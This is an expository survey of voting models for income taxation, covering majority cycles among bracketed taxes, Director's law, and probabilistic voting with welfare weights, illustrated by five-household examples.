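The rising-rate tax beats equalisation by three votes to two, the falling-rate tax beats the rising-rate tax by three to two, and equalisation beats the falling-rate tax by four to one. No other quadratic tax can beat every alternative either. Any tax that is not a mixture of equalisation and the rising-rate tax loses four to one to some mixture of the two, and every mixture loses to the rising-rate tax.

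In the example, one tax schedule wins the vote when the middle household earns 40 thousand, but none wins when it earns 55 thousand. Such sensitivity is awkward for a theory of taxation. Median income is below the mean in both cases, so this common feature of income distributions does not determine whether a vote has a winner. Curt and colleagues worked out which distributions produce one.

### Restricting the taxes on the ballot

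The most common way out is to allow only taxes of a certain form. The form can be more flexible than a flat rate. One popular choice is:

after-tax income = *k* × *y*^(1 − *p*)

Here *p* measures progressivity and the budget fixes *k*. According to *Politics and Income Taxes*, Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante (2017) found that this formula fits the American tax and transfer system very well, and that in their model preferences over *p* have a single peak. The median voter theorem then applies. But a vote on *p* cannot raise the top rate while leaving everyone else's tax alone, and many political arguments about taxes are about changes of that kind.

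A different restriction comes close to explaining why marginal rates rise with income. Marhuenda and Ortuño-Ortín (1995) compared taxes whose marginal rates never fall with taxes whose marginal rates never rise. Suppose one tax of each type raises the same revenue and neither taxes a person with no income. Jensen's inequality implies that someone with the mean income pays no more under the tax with rising rates. The same is true of everyone below the mean, because the rising-rate tax minus the other tax is a convex function of income that starts at zero. If the median income is below the mean, a majority therefore pays no more under rising rates.

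This result shows that progressive taxes beat regressive ones, but not which progressive tax wins. It also leaves out taxes such as the middle-band tax, whose marginal rate rises and then falls. Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok call the restriction "unduly ad hoc" and show that under other restrictions marginal-rate progressivity may lose its advantage.

Other researchers restrict the vote to schedules that some voter would choose for herself. Berliant and Gouveia point out in slides from 2025 that the winner of such a vote can typically lose to an excluded schedule that taxes the median voter more and everyone else less. The result is therefore stable because voters can't choose that schedule.

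In *Politics and Income Taxes*, Marcus Berliant and Pierre Boyer identify a more general condition. Under some technical assumptions, a winner exists if, whenever a majority would pay less under one allowed tax than under another, either the median voter also pays less or the first tax raises less money. A coalition of rich and poor then cannot outvote the median voter without causing a budget shortfall. The three bracketed taxes violate this condition because the middle-band tax beats the top-rate tax without the median household's vote and still balances the budget. To restore a winner, someone would have to remove a tax from the list, and their choice could decide the result.

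### Random platforms and divided parties

Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok kept the full range of tax schedules and looked for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where parties choose their proposals at random. In their model, two parties each propose a tax schedule and try to win by the largest possible margin. Whatever one party proposes, the other can find a schedule that beats it. But Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok proved that there is always a pair of mixed strategies in which neither party can do better by changing its probabilities.

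If only the three bracketed taxes were available, each party would propose the flat tax with 20% probability, the top-rate tax with 20% and the middle-band tax with 60%. Against a rival who does this, every proposal has an average margin of zero. For instance, the top-rate tax wins by three votes against the flat tax but loses by one against the middle-band tax, which the rival proposes three times as often.

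The only tax in this example whose marginal rates rise with income therefore appears just a fifth of the time. Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok similarly found that, when the full range of schedules is allowed, there is in general at least one equilibrium that gives some probability to a tax that is not marginal-rate progressive. So a majority of relatively poor voters is not enough to explain why rich democracies have rising marginal rates.

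Roemer (1998), in *The Democratic Political Economy of Progressive Income Taxation*, rejects mixed strategies because he does not think parties choose platforms at random. Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok answer that the probabilities can also represent the parties' beliefs about each other, or their average behaviour over time. This makes mixed strategies more plausible, but the model still doesn't predict which tax a particular election will produce, and after the election a majority would prefer some other tax.

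Roemer's solution relies on disagreements among three factions within each party. The opportunists want to win, the militants want a platform close to the party's ideals, and the reformists want the best expected result for the people the party represents. A party changes its platform only if its factions agree. In the division of 100, a party can always respond to its rival with a winning offer, but in Roemer's model the militants may block that offer because it betrays the party's supporters.

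With quadratic taxes, Roemer found that equilibria exist and that both parties propose progressive taxes in them, as parties of the left and right do in practice. However, this result holds when incomes are fixed or taxes have little effect on work. Roemer did not expect it to hold more generally, because parties might not favour progressive taxes if high earners responded strongly to them. His equilibrium also depends on each party's internal veto, so a majority of voters might prefer a tax that neither party can propose.

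### A budget that must balance in every case

Berliant and Gouveia look for a natural reason to exclude some tax schedules. In their model, a government must pay for a public good, such as a park, but knows only the distribution from which its citizens' productivity levels are drawn. Before it learns the actual levels, it must commit to a set of schedules, each of which would raise enough money whatever those levels turned out to be. Citizens then vote on the schedules in that set.

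This requirement makes it harder for the rich and poor to exploit the middle. A schedule that relies on heavy taxes on middle earners fails if there turn out to be few of them, so the government cannot offer it. Under Berliant and Gouveia's assumptions, the lowest taxes that meet the requirement satisfy single crossing, so the median voter's favourite among them is a majority winner.

The assumptions are strong. An extra unit of consumption must be worth the same to everyone at every income, and people's enjoyment of the public good must not depend on how much they consume or work. The government must also prepare for extreme cases, including a population in which everyone has the same ability, though a national tax office with years of data on millions of taxpayers has little reason to plan for that. And the government must commit to the set of taxes before learning people's abilities. Berliant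 and Gouveia acknowledge that there would generally be no winner if it could choose the set afterward.

The first version of Berliant and Gouveia's paper appeared in 1990, and they were still presenting it in 2025. They infer from this that research on the question has stalled "to a degree".

### Small reforms

Legislatures usually amend the existing tax schedule rather than design a new one. In *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems*, Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2020) therefore ask which changes a majority would support. They focus on monotonic reforms, in which the change in tax either never falls or never rises as income grows. One example is a tax cut that is larger for richer people.

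A majority gains from a small monotonic reform if and only if the person with the median income gains. As in Roberts's argument about linear taxes, a single break-even income separates winners from losers, so the side that includes the person with the median income has a majority.

If every reform were monotonic, a cycle would be impossible, because the median voter would gain at each step and could not return to where she started. In the bracketed example, replacing the middle-band tax with the flat tax is monotonic, but replacing the top-rate tax with the middle-band tax is not, because the poorest two and the richest pay less while the others pay more.

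Bierbrauer and colleagues also show which small reforms can benefit a majority. Suppose the five households have the flat tax, and someone proposes cutting the rate from 30% to 20% on income between 20 and 30 thousand. The four richer households each save 1 thousand in tax. Each household's transfer falls by 0.8 thousand, so the four gain 0.2 thousand each and the poorest household loses 0.8 thousand. A majority can also gain from a higher rate on income above the median, provided the increase raises revenue. Repeated reforms of both kinds would produce low marginal rates below the median and higher ones above it, with a steep rise around the median.

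The room for such changes depends on the elasticity of taxable income with respect to the share of extra income that people keep. If this elasticity is high enough, raising a top rate loses revenue and nobody gains. In *Political feasibility of French income tax reforms 2002–2019*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Boyer, Takhedmit and Vanborre (2026) found that French rates stayed below this point if the elasticity was under 0.25. With an elasticity of 0.5, rates at the start of the period were already above it. They found more room to cut marginal rates for people below the median.

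Most actual reforms are close to monotonic. *Tax reforms and political feasibility*, from the French public policy institute IPP, reports that 78% of 394 income tax reforms in 33 OECD countries between 2000 and 2016 were monotonic. Bierbrauer and colleagues used individual tax returns to study American federal reforms since the Second World War, and Boyer and colleagues studied the main French reforms from 2002 to 2019. In both countries, reforms were broadly monotonic, and a majority gained whenever the median taxpayer did.

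These studies calculate who gained from each reform but do not measure how anyone voted. They show that the median taxpayer is a good guide to what most taxpayers stood to gain, but not that the median taxpayer decides the law. Congress passed the large American tax cuts even though, at the elasticities researchers now consider plausible, they made both the median voter and most other people worse off.

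The method also does not predict a final tax. It identifies directions for reform, and a small change that helps the median voter may hurt her if Congress takes it too far. Berliant and Boyer add that the outcome of a series of reforms depends on the starting tax and on which of several popular reforms comes first.

### Ranking every schedule

A society could also replace pairwise majority voting with a rule such as the Borda count, in which each person ranks all the options. In each person's ranking, an option gains one point for every option below it and loses one for every option above it. The option with the highest total wins.

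For the three bracketed taxes, the rule gives the top-rate tax 2 points, the middle-band tax 0 and the flat tax −2. The top-rate tax wins even though three of the five households prefer the middle-band tax to it.

In *Borda optimal taxation of labour income*, Asen Ivanov used the Borda count to find a labour income tax for the United States. The Borda count needs a finite number of options, so he considered only schedules with at most four brackets, with rates and thresholds drawn from a limited list. He had 14 representative earners rank the schedules by self-interest. The winning tax had positive marginal rates at every income, and average rates that rose with income or stayed about level. It was less progressive when people responded more to taxes. With a labour supply elasticity of 1, the average rate was nearly flat between about $33,000 and $926,000.

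The winner under the Borda count depends on the list of options. Suppose someone adds a wasteful version of the middle-band tax that leaves every household 0.1 thousand worse off than the original. Everyone ranks it just below the original, which gives the original five extra points. The middle-band tax becomes the winner with 5 points, followed by the top-rate tax with 1, the flat tax with −1 and the wasteful version with −5. Ivanov excluded duplicates and schedules that waste revenue, partly because he knew the Borda count was sensitive to such changes. He also repeated the calculation with different lists, and his main findings held up well. But in a real vote, people who wanted a particular tax would have a reason to argue over what belonged on the list.

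### Why tax codes do not go round in circles

Legislatures do not cycle from a flat tax to a top-rate tax to a middle-band tax and back. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1981 why there was so much stability if the theory was right. Perhaps cycles are possible in theory but rare among real voters.

A large and varied electorate may be more predictable than three people dividing 100, and Carroll and colleagues provide some support for this. They simulated votes on several flat taxes at once and expected that there might be many possible winners, but found just one, to within the small gaps between the tax rates they tested. The rich wanted very different taxes from everyone else but were too few to win, and the poor and the middle class generally wanted the same ones. In an earlier model by Dolmas, increasing the number of types of voter from four to nine was enough to produce almost a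 single winner. But each tax in these votes had a flat rate, so the rich and poor could not propose a heavier tax on middle incomes alone, which drives the cycle among brackets.

The alternative explanation is that institutions prevent the cycles that would occur if every proposal could reach a vote. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that rules such as the division of work among committees can produce a stable outcome where free majority voting would not. Inertia can do the same. Suppose the flat tax is the law, and the only bill before the legislature is the middle-band tax. The bill fails by three votes to two and the flat tax survives, although four of the five households prefer the top-rate tax.

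A stable tax is therefore not evidence that a majority prefers it to every alternative. Tax codes are also not especially static, since the IPP figures amount to about 12 reforms per country in 17 years. The high share of monotonic reforms is consistent with an absence of cycles, but legislators may choose such reforms because their rules and habits exclude the others. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a legislature that changed its procedures while voters' interests stayed the same. If those interests kept the tax stable, it should not change after the procedures do.

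## Redistribution towards the middle class

When a poor, a middle-income and a rich person divide a fixed sum by majority vote, any two can combine against the third. Director's law is the claim that in actual democracies, public redistribution usually benefits mainly the middle class, at the expense of both rich and poor. Stigler (1970), in *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, named it after the Chicago economist Aaron Director.

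Goldberg (1976), in *On Positive Theories of Redistribution*, quotes Stigler: "Public expenditures are made for the primary benefit of the middle classes", while the poor and the rich pay a considerable part of the taxes. Stigler thought that any group in control of the state would use it for its own benefit, and that under certain conditions this group would be the middle class. Gordon Tullock made a weaker claim in 1971. He expected democracies to take some money from the wealthy but saw no obvious reason why it should go to the poor. He thought that most redistribution moved money among people in the middle class, in which case the middle class as a whole may gain little.

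The household with the median income is also decisive in the Romer–Meltzer–Richard model, but its prediction contradicts Director's law. At the winning rate of one third, the household earning 40 thousand gains 3.3 thousand and the poorest household gains 10 thousand. With a flat tax and an equal transfer, the middle cannot take money from the rich without helping the poor even more. Director's law therefore requires policies that can favour the middle over both the poor and the rich.

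### Why the middle might win

The argument for the law has three premises:

1. No majority can form without the middle.
2. The middle can form a majority with either the poor or the rich.
3. Because the middle can choose its ally, it can make both ends pay.

The two poorest and two richest of the five households could outvote the household on 40 thousand if they agreed on a policy. But the gains from many policies rise or fall steadily with income, which puts the poor and the rich on opposite sides. The middle also has less income to take, so the poor can usually gain more by joining the middle against a household with 150 thousand than by joining that household against one with 40 thousand. An alliance of rich and poor is therefore less likely, but the middle-band tax in the previous section shows that it is possible.

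Even if the middle class can choose its ally, it is also doubtful that it can make both the poor and the rich pay, because an ally who loses money has a reason to leave. The poor might accept a loss if they expected to lose even more under a government of the rich. Tax theorists have built a model in which both poor and rich voters face this kind of choice.

### The tax a middle earner would choose

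In this model, people differ only in how much they can earn per hour, and each person proposes the tax schedule that is best for them. Everyone then votes on the proposals two at a time. Röell developed the approach in a manuscript dating back to 1996. Bohn and Stuart (2003), in *Voting and Nonlinear Taxes in a Stylized Representative Democracy*, describe it as an election between candidates who cannot make binding promises. Voters choose between people, knowing that the winner will impose his or her own favourite tax. The person with the median wage beats every other candidate.

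Brett and Weymark (2017), in *Voting over selfishly optimal nonlinear income tax schedules*, derived the exact winning tax schedule for when an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose hourly wages are spread evenly between $20 and $30, and people work 80 hours a year for every dollar they keep from their last hour of work. The government spends only on transfers. The table shows the tax that a worker with the median wage of $25 would choose, with incomes and taxes in thousands of dollars a year.

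| Hourly wage | Income with no tax | Income under this tax | Marginal rate | Net tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0% | 2.1 |
| $22 | 38.7 | 47.3 | −22% | 0.3 |
| $25 | 50.0 | 51.6 | jumps from −28% to 15% | −0.7 |
| $28 | 62.7 | 54.9 | 12.5% | −0.3 |
| $30 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 0% | 0.8 |

The tax redistributes income from the poor and the rich to the middle class, as Director's law claims. The median worker is nearly $700 a year better off than with no tax, even after allowing for her extra hours of work. If she could choose only a flat tax with an equal transfer to everyone, she would pick a rate of about 1.3% and gain about $4.

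Brett and Weymark's formulas explain the pattern of marginal rates. Let *F* be the share of people with a wage below *w*, and *f* the density of people at *w*, which measures how common that wage is. Outside the flat stretch around the proposer:

marginal rate above the proposer = *B* × (1 − *F*)/*f*

marginal rate below the proposer = −*B* × *F*/*f*

Here *B* is a positive number that depends on the worker's wage and income and on how quickly the burden of work grows.

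The proposer wants to collect as much tax as possible from people with higher wages than hers. A planner who cared only about the poorest person would want the same, and so would set the same rates on these incomes. A higher marginal rate at some income raises the tax of everyone who earns more, whose share is 1 − *F*, but it also makes people at that income work less, which matters more if there are many of them. The rate falls to zero at the very top because nobody earns more.

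The proposer also wants to take money from poorer workers while keeping the tax at her own income low. The tax must therefore fall as income rises towards hers, which makes the marginal rate negative. A steeper fall takes more from everyone further down, whose share is *F*, but it also encourages people to work very long hours to reach lower-taxed incomes. The worker on $22 an hour works about 2,150 hours instead of 1,760. The most productive person in the economy would choose the same rates for these workers. The marginal rate is zero at the bottom because there is nobody poorer to take from.

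If the proposer applied these formulas all the way to her own wage, workers paid just under $25 would earn about 83 thousand and workers paid just over $25 about 36 thousand. That cannot happen, because a worker with a higher wage needs fewer hours to reach any given income and will not choose to earn less than someone with a lower wage. The proposer's best option is to have everyone with wages near hers earn the same income, which economists call bunching. In the example, half the workforce is paid between about $22.45 and $27.55, and all of these workers earn 51.6 thousand.

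The median worker wins because each voter does better under a proposer whose wage is closer to the voter's own. Brett and Weymark proved that preferences over proposers are single-peaked in this sense, so Black's theorem applies. Bohn and Stuart give an example in which a median candidate faces one at the 40th percentile of productivity. Everyone above a break-even point between the candidates' productivity levels votes for the median candidate, including the people at the top, who dislike her tax but dislike her opponent's more. She wins with about 55% of the vote.

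### Why real taxes look different

Democracies pay benefits to poor people, which is hard to reconcile with a tax that takes the most from the lowest earners. Bohn and Stuart therefore let the winner care enough about the poorest people to guarantee everyone a minimum level of consumption, and they let the government spend money on things other than redistribution. A higher guarantee lowers taxes at the bottom, so more revenue must come from people with higher incomes. Public spending has a similar effect once the poor cannot pay any more, because the money must then come from middle and high incomes. If either the guarantee or public spending is large enough, marginal rates are positive at every income.

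The tax can then rise steeply at low incomes and flatten towards the middle. Bohn and Stuart compare this with the high effective marginal rates that people face when they lose benefits as they earn more. The median candidate can still win when the tax must leave everyone with at least a minimum level of utility. *Voting over selfishly optimal nonlinear income tax schedules with a minimum-utility constraint* (Brett and Weymark, 2016) proves this for the case where an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

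A greater difficulty is that the winning schedule can lose to one that nobody proposes. In the example with hourly wages, the median worker's schedule would lose to having no tax, because only workers paid between about $23.40 and $27.60 gain from it and the other 58% would be better off without it. Nobody proposes having no tax because every person can design a tax that suits them better. The middle wins because the rules keep the rich and the poor from voting together for an alternative they both prefer. The model is therefore a precise account of how Director's law could arise, but not evidence that democratic majorities generally produce it.

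### Ends against the middle

Rich and poor voters can both oppose the spending on public services that the middle class wants. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends Against the Middle*, studied votes on a public service, such as schooling, that people can also buy privately. Rich parents who use private schools do not want to pay for state schools. Poor parents use state schools but may prefer lower taxes to better schools, because they need the money for other things. Middle-income parents want to spend the most on state schools.

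Suppose the five households, from poorest to richest, want school taxes of 4%, 5%, 7%, 8% and 0%, and each prefers rates closer to its favourite. The median of these rates is 5%, so the household on 30 thousand is decisive. If there were no private schools and the richest household wanted a rate of 9%, the median would be 7%, the rate preferred by the household on 40 thousand. When private schools are available, the two poorest households and the richest one can together keep spending below what the middle household wants.

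The middle may still benefit from the schools, because the richest household helps pay for them but does not use them. But the middle does not control how much the government spends, which is evidence against the premise that every majority must include the middle.

### Which end the middle joins

If the middle class can ally with either the poor or the rich, its choice should depend on what it has in common with each. Lupu and Pontusson (2011) argued that it sides with the poor when its income is closer to theirs than to the incomes of the rich. They compared the 90:50 ratio, which divides the earnings of a worker near the top by those of the median worker, with the 50:10 ratio, which divides the median worker's earnings by those of a worker near the bottom. Their measure of skew is high when the 90:50 ratio is large relative to the 50:10 ratio.

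The median-voter model predicts otherwise. In the five-household example, the richest household earns 3.75 times as much as the median, which earns twice as much as the poorest, so a rough measure of the skew is 3.75/2, or about 1.9. Suppose 10 thousand moves from the poorest household to the next poorest. The mean and median stay the same, so the median-voter model still predicts a tax of one third. But the median household now earns four times as much as the poorest, and the skew falls to about 0.9. On Lupu and Pontusson's account, the middle now has more in common with the rich and should want less redistribution.

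Lupu and Pontusson found that a higher skew was associated with more redistribution and social spending, after controlling for immigration as a rough measure of ethnic diversity. According to Huber and colleagues, however, Schwabish, Smeeding and Osberg (2006) found that a higher 90:50 ratio was associated with much lower social spending on the non-elderly. They argued that the rich leave public programmes for private ones as their incomes move further from everyone else's. In their own later data, Huber and colleagues found that the skew had no effect on redistribution, although a higher skew was associated with more generous social policy. The middle class's distance from the rich and the poor may affect which policies it supports, but the evidence that this changes who gains overall is weak.

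Electoral rules may also affect whether the middle class sides with the rich or the poor. Iversen and Soskice (2006) argued that it tends to side with the rich when two parties compete for power, and with the poor under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes.

In a two-party system, both parties promise centrist policies, but neither can guarantee it will keep its promise. Suppose a left-wing government would give a middle-income voter 4,000 if it stayed in the centre but take 6,000 from her if it moved left. A right-wing government would give her 1,000 if it stayed in the centre and nothing if it moved right. If each party is equally likely to keep or break its promise, she can expect to lose 1,000 on average under the left and gain 500 under the right. So she votes for the right, even though she would prefer a left-wing government that reliably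 stayed in the centre.

Under proportional representation, middle-class voters can vote for their own party, which negotiates a coalition agreement after the election. A coalition with the party of the poor can tax the rich and share the money between the two groups, while the middle-class party protects its voters from paying for the transfers. The middle class and the poor then both gain, which contradicts Director's law.

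Iversen and Soskice found that governments leaned less to the right under proportional representation, and that governments further to the right redistributed less. But even among governments with similar political leanings, those under proportional representation redistributed more. Coalitions between the middle class and the poor therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least as Iversen and Soskice measured them. They suggested that governments under proportional representation may spend more on programmes open to everyone and less on projects for particular districts.

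### Who gains in practice

In rich democracies, direct taxes and cash benefits do not generally redistribute money from the poor to the middle class. Milanovic found redistribution to the poor. He also found evidence that middle-income groups gain more in unequal countries, but it depended largely on pensions, which many recipients had helped to fund.

Stigler's claim covered more than cash redistribution, but Scervini points out in *Political economy of Director's law* that researchers have mostly studied cash because reliable data on other kinds are scarce. Public education, health care, housing and subsidies also redistribute, since people would otherwise have to pay for these things themselves. If middle-class children stay at university longer than poor children, for example, a free university could benefit the middle class at the expense of poorer taxpayers. Figures for income tax and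 cash benefits would not show this. A full test of Stigler's claim would also have to include sales taxes, which the poor pay too.

Goldberg objected, more basically, that Stigler and Tullock never defined redistribution. Both counted public schools, farm programmes and Social Security (the American public pension system), but not the enforcement of private contracts or property rights, which also affects who is rich. Both also used total spending as evidence, although a theory of political power should explain changes in spending. Goldberg argued that introducing Social Security redistributed wealth but continuing it does not, because people already expect it. On this view, this year's school budget is weak evidence of who holds power now, since most of it follows from earlier voters' decisions.

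He also rejected what he took to be the moral of both papers, that people who want to help the poor should want a smaller government. Even if the middle class gains most from public spending overall, the poor may lose more than anyone from a particular cut. Poor voters also influence some programmes, such as the state welfare spending that Husted and Kenny studied.

Director's law is therefore most plausible for services that the middle class uses most, and in places where many poor people do not vote. It is least plausible for means-tested benefits, and under electoral rules that let parties of the middle and the poor govern together. *Still a Director's Law?*, a survey of the field, concludes that Stigler relied on strong assumptions from the median-voter model, and that without them other patterns of redistribution are equally plausible.

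## Electoral competition under uncertainty and the welfare weights it implies

Most of the models so far assume that a party can predict every vote from the taxes on offer, which is partly why votes on many taxes at once are so unstable. A party can win four votes out of five by taking even a small sum from one of the five households and sharing it among the other four, and its rival can respond by doing the same to a different household.

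Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) use an example like this in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* to show why it matters what parties know. In their model, voters also care about things other than income, such as ideology or the candidates' personalities, and parties can only estimate how much. A household that loses a little money might still vote for a party it likes, so the party becomes only slightly less likely to win that vote and slightly more likely to win the other four. Since a small change in policy now has only a small effect on expected votes, there can be a policy that neither party wants to change. Economists call this approach probabilistic voting. According to Bellani and Ursprung, it is the most common way to obtain a stable outcome when parties compete on several issues.

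### From vote chances to welfare weights

Suppose parties A and B each promise a policy and want as many votes as they can expect to get. Voter *i* has wellbeing *u*ᵢ(A) under A's tax policy and *u*ᵢ(B) under B's. She also has a bias, which is how much better A's tax policy must be for her before she votes for A. It is negative if she already prefers A for other reasons. The parties don't know her bias, but they know the probability *F*ᵢ(*d*) that it is below any number *d*. So:

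chance that voter *i* chooses A = *F*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ(A) − *u*ᵢ(B))

The density *f*ᵢ, which is the slope of *F*ᵢ, determines how much this chance rises when A improves its offer. If the biases in a group are spread evenly from 10 thousand in favour of A to 10 thousand in favour of B, an offer worth 1 thousand more than B's wins over 5% of the group. If they range up to 30 thousand either way, the same offer wins over only 1.7%. The density is three times as high in the group with weaker biases, because more of its members are close to switching.

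Lindbeck and Weibull assume that incomes are fixed and that parties can promise each group a different transfer. Let *c* be a person's income after the transfer, and *u*′(*c*) the wellbeing she gets from one more unit of it. If members of a group are alike, moving a unit of money to one of them raises A's expected votes by *u*′(*c*) × *f*. At A's best policy, no shift of money between groups can gain votes, so for every group:

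*u*′(*c* under A) × *f*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) = λ

Here λ is the same for all groups. B's best policy satisfies the same condition with its own income levels and its own number in place of λ. The density is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, and the ratio *u*′(*c* under A)/*u*′(*c* under B) must be equal across groups.

The parties must therefore propose the same policy. Both have the same total to distribute, so if their policies differed, A would give more than B to some group and less to another. An extra unit of income is worth less to people who have more, so the ratio would be below 1 in the first group and above 1 in the second, which contradicts the requirement that it be the same in every group.

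When the two offers are identical, the difference in wellbeing is zero and the condition becomes *u*′(*c*) × *f*(0) = λ. The same condition describes the policy that maximises:

*W* = *f*₁(0)*u*₁ + *f*₂(0)*u*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(0)*u*ₙ

Parties that care only about votes choose the policy that maximises a weighted sum of people's wellbeing. Each person's welfare weight is the density of swing voters in their group, meaning people who would be undecided if the parties offered the same taxes. If the density is the same in every group, the weights are equal. Lindbeck and Weibull point out that selfish voters then get the income distribution that an all-powerful government would impose if it shared Jeremy Bentham's aim of maximising total happiness.

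### The flat tax under different weights

Lindbeck and Weibull did not study flat taxes, but the same reasoning applies to them. Let each of the five households represent an equally large group, and let wellbeing equal income after tax and transfer. With the simple loss formula used earlier, a slightly higher rate changes a household's income by (1 − *t*) × *m* − *y* per unit of *t*. Both parties choose the rate at which the weighted sum of these changes is zero:

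*t* = 1 − weighted mean income/*m*

With equal weights, the weighted mean is 60 thousand and the rate is zero. Now suppose biases range up to 30 thousand either way in the poorest and richest groups, 15 thousand in the groups next to them, and 10 thousand in the middle group. The weights, from poorest to richest, are then in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The weighted mean is 470/9, or 52.2 thousand, and the rate is 13%. Putting all the weight on the household with 40 thousand gives the median-voter rate of one third.

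Equal weights give a rate of zero because an extra thousand is assumed to be worth the same to everyone. Moving money from rich to poor then leaves total wellbeing unchanged, and the tax wastes some of the money. The result is very different if an extra thousand is worth more to a poor household. Wellbeing is often assumed to be the logarithm of income, so that a 10% rise is worth the same at any income. The table shows the rates under both assumptions, if rates cannot be negative.

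| Weights, poorest to richest | Wellbeing equals income | Wellbeing is the logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 29% |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 30% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 23% | 42% |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 12% |

With logarithms and equal weights, parties tax the rich because money buys more votes among the poor.

Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, had already found a related result by linking vote probabilities very closely to preferences. One such link is:

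chance that voter *i* chooses A = *u*ᵢ(A)/(*u*ᵢ(A) + *u*ᵢ(B))

Suppose wellbeing equals income and B offers a poor household 20 thousand. If A offers 22 thousand, its chance of winning the vote is 52.4%. If B offers a rich household 150 thousand and A offers 152 thousand, A's chance is only 50.3%. When the offers are equal, a 1% improvement in *u*ᵢ raises the chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. Both parties therefore maximise the sum of the logarithms of wellbeing, or equivalently the product *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ. Economists call this a Nash product, after John Nash, who used one to predict the outcome of bargaining. Maximising it for the five households gives the 29% rate in the first row of the table.

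### The case for trusting electoral competition

These results suggest that elections do better than a head count, because expected votes depend on how much each household gains or loses. The proposal in the opening section costs the poorest household 4 thousand, gives 1 thousand to each of the other four, and passes by four votes to one. If all groups have the same density and wellbeing is the logarithm of income, a party that adopts this proposal loses expected votes, because the poorest household loses nearly three times as much wellbeing as the other four gain combined. Probabilistic voting therefore gives small groups some protection against heavy losses, which they lack when a party can predict every vote.

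Competition also discourages waste. Coughlin (1982), in *Pareto optimality of policy proposals with probabilistic voting*, proved that any stable outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Even without a stable outcome, a party's best reply to a rival's fixed policy is Pareto optimal, so a series of elections will produce Pareto optimal policies, except perhaps at the start. Lindbeck and Weibull also found that parties do not promise excessively costly redistribution when transfers are expensive to administer.

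Pareto optimality is a weak standard, however. Giving all the money to one household would meet it, since any change would make that household worse off. Whether an election produces a fair tax depends on the welfare weights.

### Which groups parties reward

The weights measure how readily people change their vote, which may differ from how much they need or deserve. If pre-tax incomes are fixed, wellbeing is the logarithm of final income, and parties can move money between groups at no cost, then each group's final income is proportional to its weight. With weights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, the five households would end up with 33.3, 66.7, 100, 66.7 and 33.3 thousand. The households that earned 20 thousand and 150 thousand would each have a third of the middle household's income.

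This is an extreme form of Director's law. Lindbeck and Weibull show that it arises when poor voters lean towards one party and rich voters towards the other, so that most swing voters have middle incomes. By the same argument, policy would favour the poor if they were the least attached to either party. Parties offer less to loyal groups because one party can already count on their votes and the other has little hope of winning them.

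A group can also have a low weight because its members do not know what the parties are offering. *Political Economics* (Ponzetto 2010) presents a model in which parties weight people in proportion to their probability of being informed. If 40% of a poor group and 80% of a rich group knew the parties' tax proposals, and both groups were otherwise equally willing to switch parties, a member of the poor group would have half the weight of a member of the rich group.

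Lindbeck and Weibull find that if people stay at home when they see little difference between the parties, both parties favour groups on the border between voting for a party and not voting, and Director's law no longer holds in general. If parties maximise their chance of winning instead of their expected number of votes, both tilt their policies towards supporters of the more popular party, because those supporters' votes are more likely to decide the result. A single vote can change the result only when the others are tied, and leaving out a supporter of the more popular party makes the remaining electorate more evenly balanced.

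When parties also care about policy itself, they generally propose different policies, according to *A Model of Political Equilibrium in a Representative Democracy* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1993). Under certain conditions, the winning policy lies between the more popular party's favourite and a utilitarian optimum, so electoral competition pulls policy towards that optimum without necessarily reaching it.

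### How much uncertainty is enough

The weighted sum describes the outcome only if votes are uncertain enough. Suppose the biases in the flat-tax example were a tenth as large, ranging up to 3 thousand either way in the poorest group and 1 thousand in the middle one. If one party proposed a rate of 13%, its rival could propose a rate of one third and be certain of winning the three poorest groups, because each would gain more than its strongest bias. The 13% rate would no longer be stable, even though the relative weights were the same.

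Banks and Duggan, in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, showed that when votes are almost predictable, stable outcomes lie close to the majority winner, if there is one. With a flat tax, the majority winner would be the median voter's preferred rate, but with several brackets there may be none, so parties that can predict votes very well could again face the instability of majority voting.

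Lindbeck and Weibull give a condition that guarantees a stable outcome in their model. For every voter:

largest value of |*f*′|/*f* ≤ smallest value of |*u*″|/(*u*′)²

The left side measures how sharply the density changes as the difference between the offers changes, and it halves if all biases double. The right side measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. When the condition holds, each additional transfer to a group gains fewer votes than the last, so a party cannot gain by making a large concession to a few groups. Logarithmic wellbeing meets the condition if biases follow the logistic distribution. If they follow the normal distribution, no form of wellbeing meets it. A stable outcome may still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

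### Targeted favours

Parties can also offer benefits that don't depend on a person's income, such as a new road in a particular district. Dixit and Londregan (1994), in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*, showed that who receives these benefits depends on how well each party can deliver them. If both parties are equally good at delivering benefits to every group, they target swing voters. If each is better at delivering them to its own supporters, both may reward their core voters instead, as in machine politics.

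Suppose 90% of what a party spends on its core voters reaches them, but only 60% of what it spends on a swing group does. If the swing group is twice as responsive to what it receives, each unit spent there gains 1.2 votes for every 0.9 gained in the core, so the party courts the swing group. If the swing group is only 1.3 times as responsive, the same unit gains only 0.78 votes, so the party favors its core. The parties can then put different weights on the same people's welfare, so no single welfare function describes the election. Dixit and Londregan add that a party machine sometimes does best by taxing its core to win over other voters.

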